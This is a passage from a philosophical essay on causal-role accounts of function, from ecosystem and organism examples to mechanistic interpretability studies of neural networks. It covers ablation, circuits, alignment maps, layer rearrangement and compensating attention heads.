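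Panic attacks may satisfy Mossio and colleagues' first condition, that a trait contributes to maintaining the body's organisation, even though people live perfectly well without them. People can also live without sight, and Mossio and colleagues want the eyes to have a function. They therefore let a trait satisfy the condition if the body's *specific* organisation would not exist without it, even if the body could survive by reorganising itself. Someone with panic disorder may have organised much of their life around the attacks, avoiding crowds and staying near exits, and that specific organisation would not exist without them.

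One reply uses Moreno and Mossio's (2015) distinction between processes that constitute an organism and processes that regulate them. The nervous system regulates the adrenal glands and the circulation, partly by detecting danger. In a panic attack, it sets off a response to danger when there is none, so the regulation has gone wrong even though the glands and the heart are responding normally. This fits what doctors say about panic, but it assumes we already know how the nervous system is supposed to regulate the body. Xabier Barandiaran, who is sympathetic to explaining functions by organisation, considers this two-level treatment of malfunction unnecessarily complicated.

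A more direct reply is that panic attacks form a mere cycle. Mossio and Moreno illustrated the idea in 2010 with balls on a frictionless billiard table, which can keep one another moving forever but do not make or repair one another. Panic attacks similarly cause more panic attacks, but the rest of the body maintains the nerves and glands involved. The heart and the rest of the body, by contrast, depend on each other.

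This reply works if only contributions to maintaining the *whole* organism count. The eyes would then have a function because they help people find food and avoid danger, not because a sighted person's specific organisation requires them. But this would bring the account close to the goal account with survival as the goal. Dong and Piccinini welcome this, since they regard self-maintenance and self-production as equivalent to two of their goals, survival and development.

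Defenders can also say that scientists use closure to build models, which all simplify, and that it was never meant as a definition to test against odd cases. The cancer researcher Ana Soto and the theoretical biologist Maël Montévil, for instance, have used it to model how breast cells grown in a three-dimensional culture organise themselves into tissue. This may be a good reason to keep the idea in biology, but if closure isn't a definition, it doesn't determine which effects are functions.

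### Browsing and overbrowsing

Morrow keeps the structure of Cummins's definition and adds a condition about what would happen if circumstances changed. The account applies only to species and other components of ecosystems. Ecosystems can go through *regime shifts*, sudden changes in their overall organisation. On parts of the west coast of North America, for example, sea otters became scarcer, and the sea urchins they ate multiplied and destroyed the kelp forests.

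The otters' capacity to eat urchins helps to explain what happened to the kelp, and ecologists call eating urchins a function of otters. Eliminating urchins would also have important effects, but ecologists do not call that a function. Morrow argues that Cummins's definition cannot explain the difference, because both activities belong in serious explanations of what the ecosystem does. The same contrast appears in other cases:

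| Species or group | Function | Not a function | Why the activity is less stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | Browsing | Overbrowsing | It happens only where deer are very numerous |
| Algae | Making organic matter by photosynthesis | Forming mats on a lake | It happens only in lakes where algae can multiply rapidly |
| Decomposers | Breaking down dead matter | Depleting a lake of oxygen | It happens after a rapid growth of algae |

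One might suppose that ecologists reserve the word "function" for desirable activities. Morrow rejects this because some functions do harm. Plants that fix nitrogen, turning it into a form that other plants can use, have invaded Hawaii and altered forests that historically had little of it. Fixing nitrogen is still their function there. What matters, according to Morrow, is that a species would not lose the capacity if the ecosystem changed to another regime. A component *x* has the function of φ-ing in an ecosystem *e* if and only if:

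1. there are various explanatory accounts of *e*'s behaviours across its possible alternative regimes;
2. *x* is capable of φ-ing in every one of those regimes in which it is present; and
3. some of these accounts explain *e*'s behaviours partly by citing *x*'s capacity to φ in *e*.

The capacity must persist through a change of regime, but the species does not have to exercise it all the time. A deciduous tree photosynthesises only in some seasons, and coyotes may hunt rabbits only when rabbits are plentiful.

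The argument depends on what "capable" means. Beavers count as capable of building dams in every regime because they can build them given suitable conditions. By the same standard, deer could overbrowse any forest, given enough deer. Morrow has to answer that the number of deer is part of the regime, so that overbrowsing is impossible in a forest with few deer, whereas beavers can still build when the regime changes.

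This condition handles changing ecosystems better than the self-maintenance account does. Earthworms introduced to parts of North America eat fallen leaves, which disrupts the existing ecosystem and may eventually help maintain a new one. Morrow objects that on the self-maintenance account, eating leaves would become a function only after the new ecosystem had stabilized. But ecologists knew it was a function before they knew it could cause a regime shift. Morrow makes a similar objection to Antoine Dussault and Frédéric Bouchard, who proposed in 2017 that a species' functions are its contributions to an ecosystem's propensity to persist. Some coral reefs may soon collapse, but ecologists still ascribe functions to the species living on them.

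Morrow's account is about ecosystems, so it does not directly address the heart's noise. The closest case is the sound of a beaver gnawing a tree. Morrow calls this a mere effect because it does not contribute to relevant explanations, and thinks Cummins's definition already excludes it. But some ecologists study the soundscapes of forests, and beavers gnaw audibly in every regime where they fell trees. If a forest's soundscape is one of its behaviours, making gnawing sounds satisfies the definition. The heart also thumps whether the body is resting, running or ill, so requiring stability would not exclude that noise either.

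Morrow could say that soundscapes are not among the behaviours that matter, but this would make functions depend on ecologists' interests. The account already does this to some extent, because ecologists consider only regimes that are likely and relevant to their field. Morrow expects some functions to change as the climate changes and ecologists come to regard different regimes as normal. Ecologists thus partly decide which regimes count, although whether a species keeps a capacity in a given regime is a fact about the ecosystem.

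Predrag Šustar also modified Cummins's definition in *Neo-functional Analysis* (2007). Drawing on molecular biology, he added phylogenetic restrictions, which make causal-role functions depend partly on evolutionary history, and argued that this brings the rival theories of function closer together. Shared ancestry alone would not exclude the heart's noise, since ancestral hearts made noise too. Excluding it would require a claim about what selection favoured, which would make the result close to a selected-effect function.

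### Which accounts escape Cummins's argument?

Cummins had argued that anyone who fixes a favoured condition in advance must either treat maintaining it as a further function or merely report that biologists reserve the word "function" for what contributes to it. Boorse avoids the first option because he defines a goal by how a system behaves. He still has to explain why contributing to a goal makes something a function, and the marble seems to be a case where contributing to a goal is not enough.

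Dong and Piccinini have to explain why their list contains these four goals. They say populations must pursue them to continue existing. This is plausible for survival and reproduction, but many species persist without helping any other. Even for survival, the claim explains why the goal matters to the population rather than why biologists call contributions to it functions.

Mossio and colleagues have a better answer. They argue that a part's function helps to explain why the part is still there. A heart needs blood and would soon die if it stopped pumping, so its pumping this morning is part of the reason it is still there this afternoon. Cummins had objected that pumping can't be what caused the heart to exist, but this account explains how the heart persists, not how it arose. It doesn't rely on natural selection or a designer.

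A drawback of this answer is that if pigeons stopped gaining anything by flying, Mossio and colleagues would have to say that enabling flight was no longer a function of their wings. Cummins thought it still would be, and anatomists would probably agree with him.

Cummins's argument doesn't apply to Morrow's definition, which sets no goal and covers any ecosystem behaviour that ecologists want to explain. For the same reason, the definition can't determine which behaviours they should want to explain.

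## How the objection arises for trained neural networks

Cummins's favourite example of functional analysis was a computer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how artificial neural networks work inside, explain networks in much the same way. They choose something a network can do and try to explain it by what the network's parts do. Unlike physiologists, they can observe and alter any part they like. But the liberality objection still applies, because even complete knowledge of what the parts do leaves open which of their effects are functions.

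A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers. It consists of units, also called neurons, arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The number it passes on is its activation. During training, a program runs the network on examples and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the errors. Engineers therefore don't choose each weight themselves, and nobody needs to know what any particular unit will end up doing. To find out, researchers often use ablation, in which they neutralise part of the network and see what changes. For example, they may set a unit's activation to zero or to its average value.

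### A network with two hidden units

Consider a network small enough to work out by hand. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each of which is 0 or 1. Between the inputs and the output y are two "hidden" units, h₁ and h₂:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

So h₁ is 1 only when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, and h₂ is 1 only in the opposite case. There are four possible inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y | y without h₁ | Is exactly one input 1? | Is x₂ 1 and x₁ 0? |
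|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

If an output of 1 means "yes", then in all four cases the network's output correctly indicates whether exactly one input is 1. If we ablate h₁ by setting it to zero, the output is wrong when only x₁ is 1 and right in the other three cases, so h₁ helps the network perform this task.

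Now suppose someone uses the same network to find out whether x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0. The network is right in three cases out of four, because it wrongly outputs "yes" when only x₁ is 1. Ablating h₁ removes this error and makes the network right in all four cases, so relative to this task, h₁ only produces a mistake.

Cummins's definition gives h₁ a function either way:

| Symbol | Detecting that exactly one input is 1 | Making the error |
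|---|---|---|
| *S* | the network | the network |
| ψ | output 1 when exactly one input is 1 | wrongly answer "yes" to the second question when only x₁ is 1 |
| *x* | h₁ | h₁ |
| φ | become 1 when only x₁ is 1 | become 1 when only x₁ is 1 |
| *A* | h₁ detects one way for the inputs to differ, h₂ detects the other, and the output adds them | h₁ becomes 1 in this case, and the output adds it to h₂, which is 0 |

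In both columns h₁ can do what φ requires, and the account is true and explains the output completely. Cummins might reply that the account of the error has little explanatory interest, since only one hidden unit does anything. But one can analyse the network's whole pattern of answers to the second question, three right and one wrong. This pattern is the same behaviour as detecting that exactly one input is 1, described differently, so the same account explains it and must get the same score. Circulation and the spread of melanoma had different mechanisms, whereas here a single mechanism produces both the success and the error.

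Under Cummins's definition, the task on which someone trained a network does not determine what functions it has, because the definition does not refer to how a thing came about. It makes no difference whether training produced the weights or someone chose them by hand. One can also vary the containing system, for instance by treating the network as part of a larger program in which its mistakes do something useful.

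### Looking for the Donkey Kong transistor

Ablating h₁ was informative because we already knew how the network worked. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried ablation and other neuroscience methods on a more complicated system that engineers also understand completely, a simulation of the MOS 6502 microprocessor. The Apple I and an early Atari games console used this type of chip, and other researchers had reconstructed its wiring from microscope images.

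The chip has 3,510 transistors, which act as switches. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start each of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of another 1,560 kept all three games from starting. That leaves at most 385 that mattered to some of the games but not to others.

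Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games, but Jonas and Kording call it "grossly misleading" to describe one of these as a Donkey Kong transistor. The transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as circuits for adding numbers, and one that matters to only one of these games might well matter to a fourth.

Cummins's definition works fairly well here, because it bases functions on an analysis of how a system does something, and a lesion doesn't provide one. To explain how the chip starts Donkey Kong, one has to describe how it fetches instructions, stores numbers and adds them. In that explanation the transistor might be a switch in an adding circuit, and switching is its function relative to that explanation. An explanation of how the chip starts Space Invaders would probably mention similar circuits. So the study gives reason for caution about using lesions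 as evidence for functions, but it doesn't show that Cummins allows too many functions.

The 1,565 transistors whose loss made no difference may have functions too. Some could be redundant, like Cummins's left kidney. The simulation covered only the start of a game, so others may matter only later. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip performed a single operation repeatedly. In Cummins's terms, this would mean choosing a better capacity to analyse.

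Researchers have met a similar difficulty in language models, which are networks trained to predict text. They try to explain a particular behaviour by finding a *circuit*, a small set of components and connections responsible for it. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the circuits for different tasks. Circuits made of large components consist mostly of the same blocks of units whatever the task, so finding a block in one of them reveals little about how the model does that particular task. Circuits made of individual neurons differ more between tasks, but they also differ between inputs for the same task.

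Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gives a clear example of neurons that a model needs for a task but that seem to contain nothing specific to it. A small language model answered questions about capital cities by choosing between two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced its preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But the selected neurons don't seem to store facts about capitals, because the model's preference barely changed when Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions. The activations were nearly the same for every question, so the neurons seem to supply a steady signal that the model needs, much as a washing machine needs electricity.

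Supplying this signal can still be a Cummins function of the neurons, relative to the model's capacity to name capitals, because an adequate account of that capacity might well have to mention it. This is the problem of too many contributors. It is harder to dismiss here than in the case of the heart's contribution to the body's weight, because the model works worse without the signal.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

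Choosing a capacity doesn't settle how to divide a network into parts, even when there are only two hidden units. One can treat h₁ and h₂ as separate detectors, each for one way the inputs can differ, or as a single part that indicates whether the inputs match. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) treat an identical pair of units in a larger network as a single part.

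Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched in two ways for explanations of a small network and counted how many they found. They had trained the network, which has two hidden layers of three units each, to detect whether exactly one input is 1.

First, they listed every possible circuit and ran each one without the rest of the network. Of these, 85 did the task perfectly. They then tried to interpret the units in each of the 85 circuits as logical operations such as AND and OR. To do this, they divided each unit's activations into those that count as 0 and those that count as 1, consistently with the labels of the units feeding into it. Each circuit had 535.8 acceptable interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total.

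Second, they started from two algorithms for the task and searched for groups of units that could correspond to each algorithm's intermediate steps. Changing the activations of a group had to affect the output exactly as changing the corresponding step would. In all, 159 ways of matching units to steps passed this test, including some for each algorithm.

The problem got worse as the networks grew. With five units in each hidden layer instead of two, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 by the first method and from 8 to 3,700 by the second. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, though adding tasks beyond the fourth made no clear difference. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

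The accounts of the network differ even though they all give the same type of explanation of the same behaviour, so investigators' different interests can't explain the variety. The problem resembles that of dividing the heart into ten horizontal slices, except that there is no standard division of the network to prefer. If all these accounts are appropriate and adequate, Cummins's definition gives the units different functions relative to each.

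Some of the variety is less worrying than it seems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a tiny system in which two units copy the input and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit would be enough, so there are two equally small circuits, and preferring the smallest can't decide between them. But only the account that includes both units always gives the right output when someone sets one of them by hand. Cummins would have included both anyway, because each contributes to the output, just as each kidney helps to clean the blood. Many of the 85 circuits may likewise describe what a piece of the network could do alone rather than what it contributes alongside the rest.

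This doesn't help with the hundreds of interpretations of a single circuit, because they all describe the same units. For example, a unit that adds two binary inputs has an activation of 0, 1 or 2. If we count any activation above 0 as "on", the unit detects whether at least one input is 1, and if we count only 2, it detects whether both are. Both descriptions are true of the unit. They compete only when we ask which explains what the network does next, and the tests that Méloux and colleagues used often leave several candidates.

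*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that there can't be a unique interpretation, because each one depends on a chosen level of abstraction. This is reasonable when one explanation is a more detailed version of another. But with their first method, Méloux and colleagues interpreted every circuit at the level of logical operations and still found thousands of incompatible interpretations.

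One suggestion is that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Cummins could agree, since he never claimed that a capacity has only one analysis. But people who ask what a unit does usually want to know whether it detects one thing rather than another, and accepting several analyses gives them a list of functions instead.

### Fitting any algorithm to any network

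So far the parts have been units or groups of units. But a network may spread a piece of information over many units, each of which also helps carry other information. To find it, researchers have to combine the units' activations according to a rule called an *alignment map*. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if this rule can be arbitrarily complicated.

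They proved that any algorithm for a task then fits any network that does the task, under five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
2. Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
3. Every layer can lead to every possible output, given suitable activations.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network does the task correctly.

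An algorithm "fits" a network if changing the value at one of its steps always has the same effect on the answer as changing the corresponding combination of activations in the network. The new values must be ones that some input could produce.

Sutter and colleagues also looked for such maps in practice. One network received two pairs of items and was trained to classify whether the pairs were alike, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or in neither. With a complicated map, two of the three algorithms they tried fitted the trained network almost perfectly at every layer. The third algorithm's fit stayed at around 50 per cent, which they attributed to the map still not being powerful enough. One of the successful algorithms achieved a fit of over 80 per cent even when the network's weights were random.

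They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to supply the recipient's name at the end of sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The proposed algorithm works out the answer from the order in which the names appear. It fitted models with random weights perfectly, although these models can't do the task at all.

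A random network can't complete such sentences, so it has no such capacity to analyse under Cummins's definition, and the network's parts gain no functions from the experiment. The experiment does show that a good fit is poor evidence of a function when the map is complicated, because the map itself can do much of the computation. The fit was poor when Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names they hadn't used to construct it.

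The proof is more troublesome because it is about networks that *can* do the task. If any combination of activations counts as a part, however complicated, one can find parts that correspond to the steps of any suitable algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard compare this to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who showed that an undemanding definition of computation makes it trivial for a physical system to carry out a program. Geiger and colleagues write that on the corresponding definition for networks, given minimal conditions, "every neural network implements every algorithm". They think the maps still have some value, since each one shows how to control the network predictably, but that a good explanation should also help to predict what the network will do with new inputs.

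Simpler maps can mislead too. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) used linear maps, which only multiply activations by fixed numbers and add the results. They tested whether Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters, adds two-digit numbers by carrying a one. If it does, something in its activations should represent the carry, and switching this off during the sum 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81.

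They found a combination of activations that let them make such changes. But when they removed the relevant part of the activations, the model still got 98.8 per cent of its sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. The map had linked two things that the model doesn't normally connect: a difference in activations between sums that involve carrying and sums that don't, and a way of shifting the answer by ten. The small drop in accuracy is strong evidence that the model doesn't add in this way, though it is not conclusive, since other parts of a model can sometimes compensate for what was removed.

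An account of addition that cites this combination as the carry would therefore probably be false, and Cummins's definition does not assign functions based on false accounts. However, Cummins also lets us choose a different capacity to explain, such as the model's tendency to shift its answer by ten when someone manipulates these activations. The combination does contribute to that tendency, and the explanation is correct and not especially simple. This change of capacity is much like moving from the body's capacity to circulate blood to its susceptibility to melanoma.

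### Many circuits or one mechanism?

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are very different from large language models, so it matters whether language models also have many rival explanations. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was always to copy the next item of a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Only the words varied, from rare to common in the training data.

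The circuits had different connections, but connections that appeared only in the circuits for rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In every model except the smallest, a core of connections shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search method was picking out different samples of a single computation. If so, a connection that appears in one circuit and not in another may have the same function relative to both versions of the task. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its circuits were not interchangeable in this way, so one can't assume that different circuits always do the same thing.

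Yavuz's second experiment shows how redundancy can arise within a small group of neurons. The questions took two steps, such as naming the capital of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, where the first step gives France and the second Paris. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. In three small language models, this usually made the model rank the intermediate answer, such as France, above the correct one.

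Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of a group of twelve neurons and found that a few neurons were often enough to change the model's preference. Among the questions for which the whole group changed the preference, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so in 3 out of 10, 7 out of 10 and 7 out of 8 cases, depending on the model. So we can't call either subset *the* part responsible for the change.

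Cummins can again say that both subsets contribute. But it is less clear what they contribute to, because activations from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the model's preference for the right answer. Some of the neurons may help the model reach "Paris", while others may only be able to disrupt the answer when someone interferes with them. A neuron of the second kind is much like h₁ when h₁ causes an error. Cummins's definition gives it a function in getting the answer wrong, but none in answering the question.

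## Whether restrictions on organisation carry over to networks

Cummins, Craver and Davies all tried to exclude unwanted functions by setting requirements for how a system is organised. In biology, this excluded the heart's contribution to the body's weight, but not the role of marrow cells in helping a melanoma to spread. It is even less likely to work in a large network, where billions of connections link very simple units whatever the network is doing. Less obviously, the same requirements can also reject functions for which researchers have good evidence.

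### Simple units, sophisticated capacities

By Cummins's measures, an analysis is better when it shows how simple parts, organised in a complex way, produce something more sophisticated than the parts and different in type. The units in a language model's network do only simple arithmetic, but the model can translate a letter or correct a computer program. An analysis that explained how the units produce a translation would score as highly as Cummins's own example of the computer.

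But an analysis of almost anything else the model does would too. Naming the wrong capital takes as many units as naming the right one. Even a network with random weights, which can't do any useful task, turns each sentence into a particular list of numbers, and explaining how it does so would involve the same simple units in an equally complicated arrangement. Cummins could reply that this is not a sophisticated capacity. But it is one if "sophisticated" means that it takes a long program to explain. If the word means useful or clever, he is relying on the kind of goal he wanted to avoid.

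The measures still exclude a few things. For example, each weight takes up storage space and so adds to the size of the network's file. This is like the heart's contribution to the body's weight, and it scores zero on every measure.

Restrictions on organisation can also exclude too much, because of how language models combine their parts' results. Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each word of a text and passes these lists through a stack of layers, which all have the same structure. Each layer adds its results to the lists. A layer contains *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of ordinary units. After the last layer, the model converts the last word's list into a score for every possible next word. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, show that, apart from a scaling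 factor, each possible word's score is the sum of the layers' contributions to it.

A well-known example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should supply "Mary". Three attention heads, called *name movers*, help by raising that name's score. Raising a name's score is the same type of task as giving it a high score and is hardly simpler, and the heads' contributions mostly just add up. At this level of detail, the analysis does about as badly as the analysis of how the skull protects the brain. It would do better if it also covered how the model works out which name to copy, but one can know what the name movers do without knowing that.

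### Swapping the hidden units

Craver asks whether the whole is more than an aggregate, using Wimsatt's four conditions. In the small network with two hidden units, the output y is h₁ + h₂, and it is 1 when exactly one input is 1. One can apply the conditions to the number y or to the network's ability to detect that exactly one input is 1:

| Condition for a mere aggregate | The number y | The ability to detect that exactly one input is 1 |
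|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts or swapping them makes no difference | Met: h₁ + h₂ is the same as h₂ + h₁ | Met, as long as both units are still there |
| Adding or removing parts changes only the amount | Met: without h₁, y is smaller or stays the same | Not met: without h₁, the network detects only the case where x₂ is 1 and x₁ is 0 |
| Taking the whole apart and putting it back together makes no difference | Met: one can add the two numbers at any time | Doubtful: neither unit has the ability alone, but adding their values restores it |
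| The parts do not help or hinder one another | Met: neither unit acts on the other | Met, for the same reason |

As a number, y is a perfect aggregate, like the volume of the gin. Swapping the values of h₁ and h₂ never changes y. By this test h₁ has no mechanistic role in producing y, although it is the only hidden unit that responds when x₁ alone is 1. Craver's best reply is that we want to explain the network's ability to detect something, and this ability fails the second condition. That seems right, but then whether h₁ has a mechanistic role depends on how someone describes the output.

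If swapping h₁ and h₂ means that they trade places but keep all their connections, only their labels change. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) gives the general rule that reordering the hidden units in a layer of a plain layered network, along with their weights, does not change what the network computes. It is as if a surgeon moved the heart to the other side of the chest with all its vessels still attached. A unit's position within its layer is therefore irrelevant, and only the pattern of connections is left of the spatial organisation that Craver describes.

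If a copy of h₂ replaces h₁, y is 2 when only x₂ is 1, and 0 when only x₁ is 1, so the network no longer does its job. Copying therefore shows a difference between the units that does not show when they are swapped.

### Rearranging the layers of a language model

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, tried both kinds of change on whole layers. Their main models were Llama 2, in a version with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and BERT-Large, which has 24 layers. They left the first and last few layers alone, because models cope badly without them, and changed how the middle layers ran:

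| What happened to the middle layers | Effect on performance |
|---|---|
| The model skipped them | Gradual decline |
| They all ran at once on the same input, and the model averaged their results | Gradual decline, smaller than from skipping, except on mathematical word problems |
| They ran in reverse order | A smaller decline still |
| They ran in random order | One of the smallest declines |
| Copies of the centre layer replaced them | Rapid fall to the level of guessing |

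Replacing the middle layers with copies of one of them does harm, so the layers must do different things and are not interchangeable like spoonfuls of gin, even though their order matters surprisingly little. But the damage from copying is a poor measure of how much the replaced layers contribute, because skipping the same layers does less harm. Sun and colleagues suggest that repeating one layer pushes the lists of numbers outside the range that later layers can use.

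The order of the layers mattered more for mathematics and reasoning than for common-sense tasks. In one example, the model with parallel layers set up a sum about the price of clothes correctly but calculated three times $16.50 as $50.50. So the same layers can be close to an aggregate relative to one capacity and organised relative to another. This fits Craver's view that a part's role is tied to a particular activity of the whole. Sun and colleagues also found that changing the order harmed the performance of Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters, more than that of Llama 2.

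Testing a model with only small rearrangements can make it look less organised than it is. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 per cent of their accuracy. But *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that swapping blocks of eight layers in the middle of an ordinary model reduced its accuracy to chance on the tasks tested. Lad and colleagues propose that models work in four broad stages, from combining neighbouring words to sharpening the final prediction. If so, swapping neighbouring layers would usually keep each one within its stage, while swapping large blocks would put whole stages in the wrong order.

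The order of layers can also matter throughout a network. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026) describes transformers that make predictions from tables of data. Shuffling their layers reduced average accuracy from 80.6 to 65.0 per cent, and the original order did better on 58 of 60 datasets.

Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, separates two operations that Wimsatt's first condition combines. *Interchange* swaps two layers, and *replacement* copies one layer over another. Garcia measured how much each operation changed a model's predictions, and interchange never changed them more than replacement did. On this measure, a change below 0.05 is negligible, and one of 0.10 or more means the layers do meaningfully different things. In Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, replacement changed predictions by less than 0.05 for 27 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers. In Qwen3, a model of the same size,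 it changed them by at least 0.10 for every such pair.

Two layers that can replace each other may both be doing necessary work, like two of Wimsatt's amplifiers in a row. Llama's layers 11 and 12 were the easiest to replace with each other, with a score of 0.005, yet deleting layer 11 made the model 9.2 per cent worse at predicting text on perplexity, a standard measure. Replaceability therefore does not show that most of Llama's layers lack distinct functions, and Craver's account should not make being irreplaceable a condition for having a function.

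Rearranging layers sometimes improves performance. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that repeating a block of four middle layers, without further training, improved performance on simple reasoning tasks. Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, had six models skip or repeat blocks of layers while answering mathematical questions. For 72 per cent of the questions, at least one of 100 arrangements gave the right answer, compared with 28 per cent for the normal order. This compares a hundred attempts with one, so it greatly exaggerates the benefit. With five attempts each, the figures were 43 per cent for the five best arrangements and 37 per cent for ordinary random sampling.

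These results show that the layers' arrangement matters, since rearranging an aggregate would not improve it. When a correction to an answer depended on an arrangement with several changes, undoing one change spoiled it in 45 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. But the results also add to the number of functions. A layer may help correct an answer only when it runs twice, which never happens in normal use. It then has a Cummins function in the rearranged model that it lacks in the original. Anatomists find similar unused capacities when they test a muscle beyond its normal range, but a researcher can rearrange a network in far more ways.

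### Parts that compensate for one another

Under Craver's later test, a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes the whole and changing the whole changes the part. Ablation seems ideal for checking the first condition, but other parts of the network may compensate for the loss.

McGrath and colleagues studied this in a language model with 7 billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one attention layer by replacing its output with output from other prompts. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the fall in the favoured word's score. Some of this compensation came from a later attention layer that began to contribute more, and the rest came from later blocks of units that normally lower the favoured word's score but now lowered it less.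 At layer 23 of 32, where the pattern was clearest, the compensation accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in the changes that followed an ablation.

McGrath and colleagues ask which part of the model is responsible for the answer, the layer that contributes to it in the intact model or the layers that compensate when that layer is removed. Cummins's treatment of kidneys suggests that the original layer keeps its function even if the model can produce the answer without it. But the second kidney in his example cleans the blood all the time, while a backup in a network may do nothing until another part fails.

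The name movers in GPT-2 small appear to have such backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that the model normally favours the right name over the wrong one by a margin of 2.57, and that removing all three name movers changes this by only 0.28. Eight other heads make up for most of the loss. Removing these as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

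Gong and colleagues also proved that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant part when researchers examine each part separately in the intact model. They therefore measured how much more each head mattered once the name movers were removed. Given one known backup and one other head, this method ranked the backup higher about 94 per cent of the time. The best method that used only the intact model did so about 67 per cent of the time.

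An adequate account of how the intact model names Mary need not mention a completely dormant backup. Such a backup has a function only relative to a different capacity, naming Mary after someone has removed the name movers. An emergency generator likewise has a function even if the power never fails, but its owner installed it for power cuts, whereas nobody removes a model's heads in ordinary use.

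Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the parts that compensate are active all along, not dormant. They studied how four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two units carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied this signal by degrees instead of deleting it. If a backup switches on when the signal is lost, its contribution should stay level and then rise. The measured response was closer to a straight line, so the other parts seemed to be responding in proportion to the signal all along. Of the 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 reliably responded to it, and 52 of those opposed it. When the signal weakened, they opposed it less, which looked like repair.

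This evidence comes mainly from a single task with one-word answers, though seven of the ten heads that could be tested in GPT-2 small followed the same pattern. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that weaker opposition may not be the whole explanation. When ten heads that retrieve information were removed one at a time from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the heads that normally suppress copying almost stopped doing so, but backup heads also contributed more. Cutting only the direct connections from the missing heads to the backups did not produce the same response, so the backups seem to react by a less direct route.

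For Craver, a part that counteracts another is a sign of organisation, because it violates Wimsatt's fourth condition. It therefore has a mechanistic role even though it weakens the right answer. One can describe this role as keeping the model from becoming too confident or as making it more likely to be wrong, and both descriptions fit Craver's requirement equally well.

Compensation also makes his intervention test miss parts that matter. The causal-path test, which excluded the heart's thump, excludes almost no units in a network, because nearly every unit passes its activation on to later units and is therefore on a path from the input to the output.

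Craver's restriction excludes contributions to the size of a file, and the path test also excludes the heat that a unit's calculations produce in the computer. The restriction does not exclude roles in producing mistakes. If we apply Wimsatt's conditions strictly, it also wrongly rejects parts whose contributions add up, such as h₁ and, to a large extent, the name movers.

### Levels when units are shared

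Davies requires a system to have a higher-level capacity that arises from organised capacities at a lower level. A transformer seems to have levels of this kind. Units form blocks, blocks and attention heads form layers, and the layers form the model. Circuits come somewhere in between. The layers are all at the same level, each passing its output to the next, although people often speak of higher and lower layers.

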